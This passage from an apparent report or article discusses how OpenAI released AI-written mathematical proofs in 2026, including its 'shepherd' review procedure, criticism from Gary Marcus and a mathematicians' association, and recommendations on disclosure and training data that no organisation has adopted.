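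The advisers described the release as "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was harsher, complaining that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the model's design or training, or even whether the model wrote each proof in one attempt or by repeated correction. *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) concludes that nobody can therefore tell whether the model's ability extends beyond mathematics. Marcus also said the failure rate was unknown. The figure of 4,000 attempts largely answers that complaint, but his others stand.

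The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) accused OpenAI of ignoring the group's central premise while claiming legitimacy from it. AHM called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. AHM is right about the premise, since the group's opening request was to stop. But the group also wrote that companies that do produce significant results should release them responsibly and as soon as possible, so keeping the proofs secret once OpenAI had them would have gone against that advice too. The better-supported complaint is that OpenAI followed the parts of the advice that were easy for it to follow and supplied prompts for only ten of its hundreds of results.

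### OpenAI's post of 26 October

OpenAI tried a different procedure later that month for three more results. One was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Roughly, the conjecture is that a wave can focus extremely sharply only for brief moments. The other two were a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow certain computations must be, and a result on the mathematical foundations of particle physics.

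In OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". It asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand the results, and they advised a different way of releasing each one. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, reports the details:

| Result | How OpenAI handled it |
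|---|---|
| Local smoothing | Published the AI-written proof and its Lean version directly, as on 6 October |
| Exponential time hypothesis | Asked three specialists to lead the work of checking, studying and explaining a disproof already verified in Lean |
| Particle physics | Asked experts, including Nobel laureates, to take part in a review |

The computer science procedure is the most promising. Two of the three specialists, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, had proposed the hypothesis with Francis Zane, and the third, Ryan Williams, is a leading expert on the subject. Hundreds of papers assume the hypothesis, so someone has to work out which of their conclusions still hold. Few people are better placed than these three to do that, or more likely to notice an idea that lacks a citation.

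"Raw research data" candidly describes a proof that nobody has digested, without presenting it as a finished contribution. Releasing a proof on those terms also shifts work from the company to mathematicians. A month earlier, the advisory group had asked companies to improve the writing and citations themselves, and had insisted that they not direct how people come to understand the results. OpenAI did ask experts how to proceed, but it chose those experts itself. It obtained the local smoothing proof on 18 October, nearly three weeks after the group's opening request, so it had evidently continued to attempt advanced problems with its own models.

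Lack of transparency remained the main complaint. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), published ten days after the post, argues that it was still causing problems two months after the company's first advances. Letting experts choose how to release a proof doesn't show how the model found it. OpenAI also describes its release process as still evolving and its October procedure as an experiment, so neither binds the company for its next result.

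### Recommendations without takers

The organizations described here have mostly adopted recommendations about disclosure, responsibility and formal proof. None has adopted the Leiden Declaration's proposals that developers should need consent to train on authors' work, or that publishing agreements should let authors opt out. OpenAI's October post discusses releasing results but does not address training data, although the fiercest argument over Navier–Stokes was about what its model might have learned from unpublished drafts.

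None of these bodies has promised legal representation to mathematicians who negotiate with companies, or guaranteed that a company's employees and contributors may speak openly about its policies. The Harvard participants favour lasting partnerships between universities, industry and government, guided by mathematicians, but a partnership doesn't in itself provide legal representation. No funder among these bodies has said it will judge industrial collaborations by the declaration's values. Avigad's institute is probably the closest to the proposed public laboratories, but the National Science Foundation launched it months before the declaration appeared.

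Some recommendations need more work before anybody can adopt them. From 22 September to 17 November, the Fields Institute in Toronto held online panels, each of which treated two or three recommendations as unsolved practical problems. An opt-out from AI training is simpler to adopt than most. A society that owns journals could add an opt-out clause to its publishing agreement without any company's approval, although the clause would not cover copies of the same papers on arXiv.
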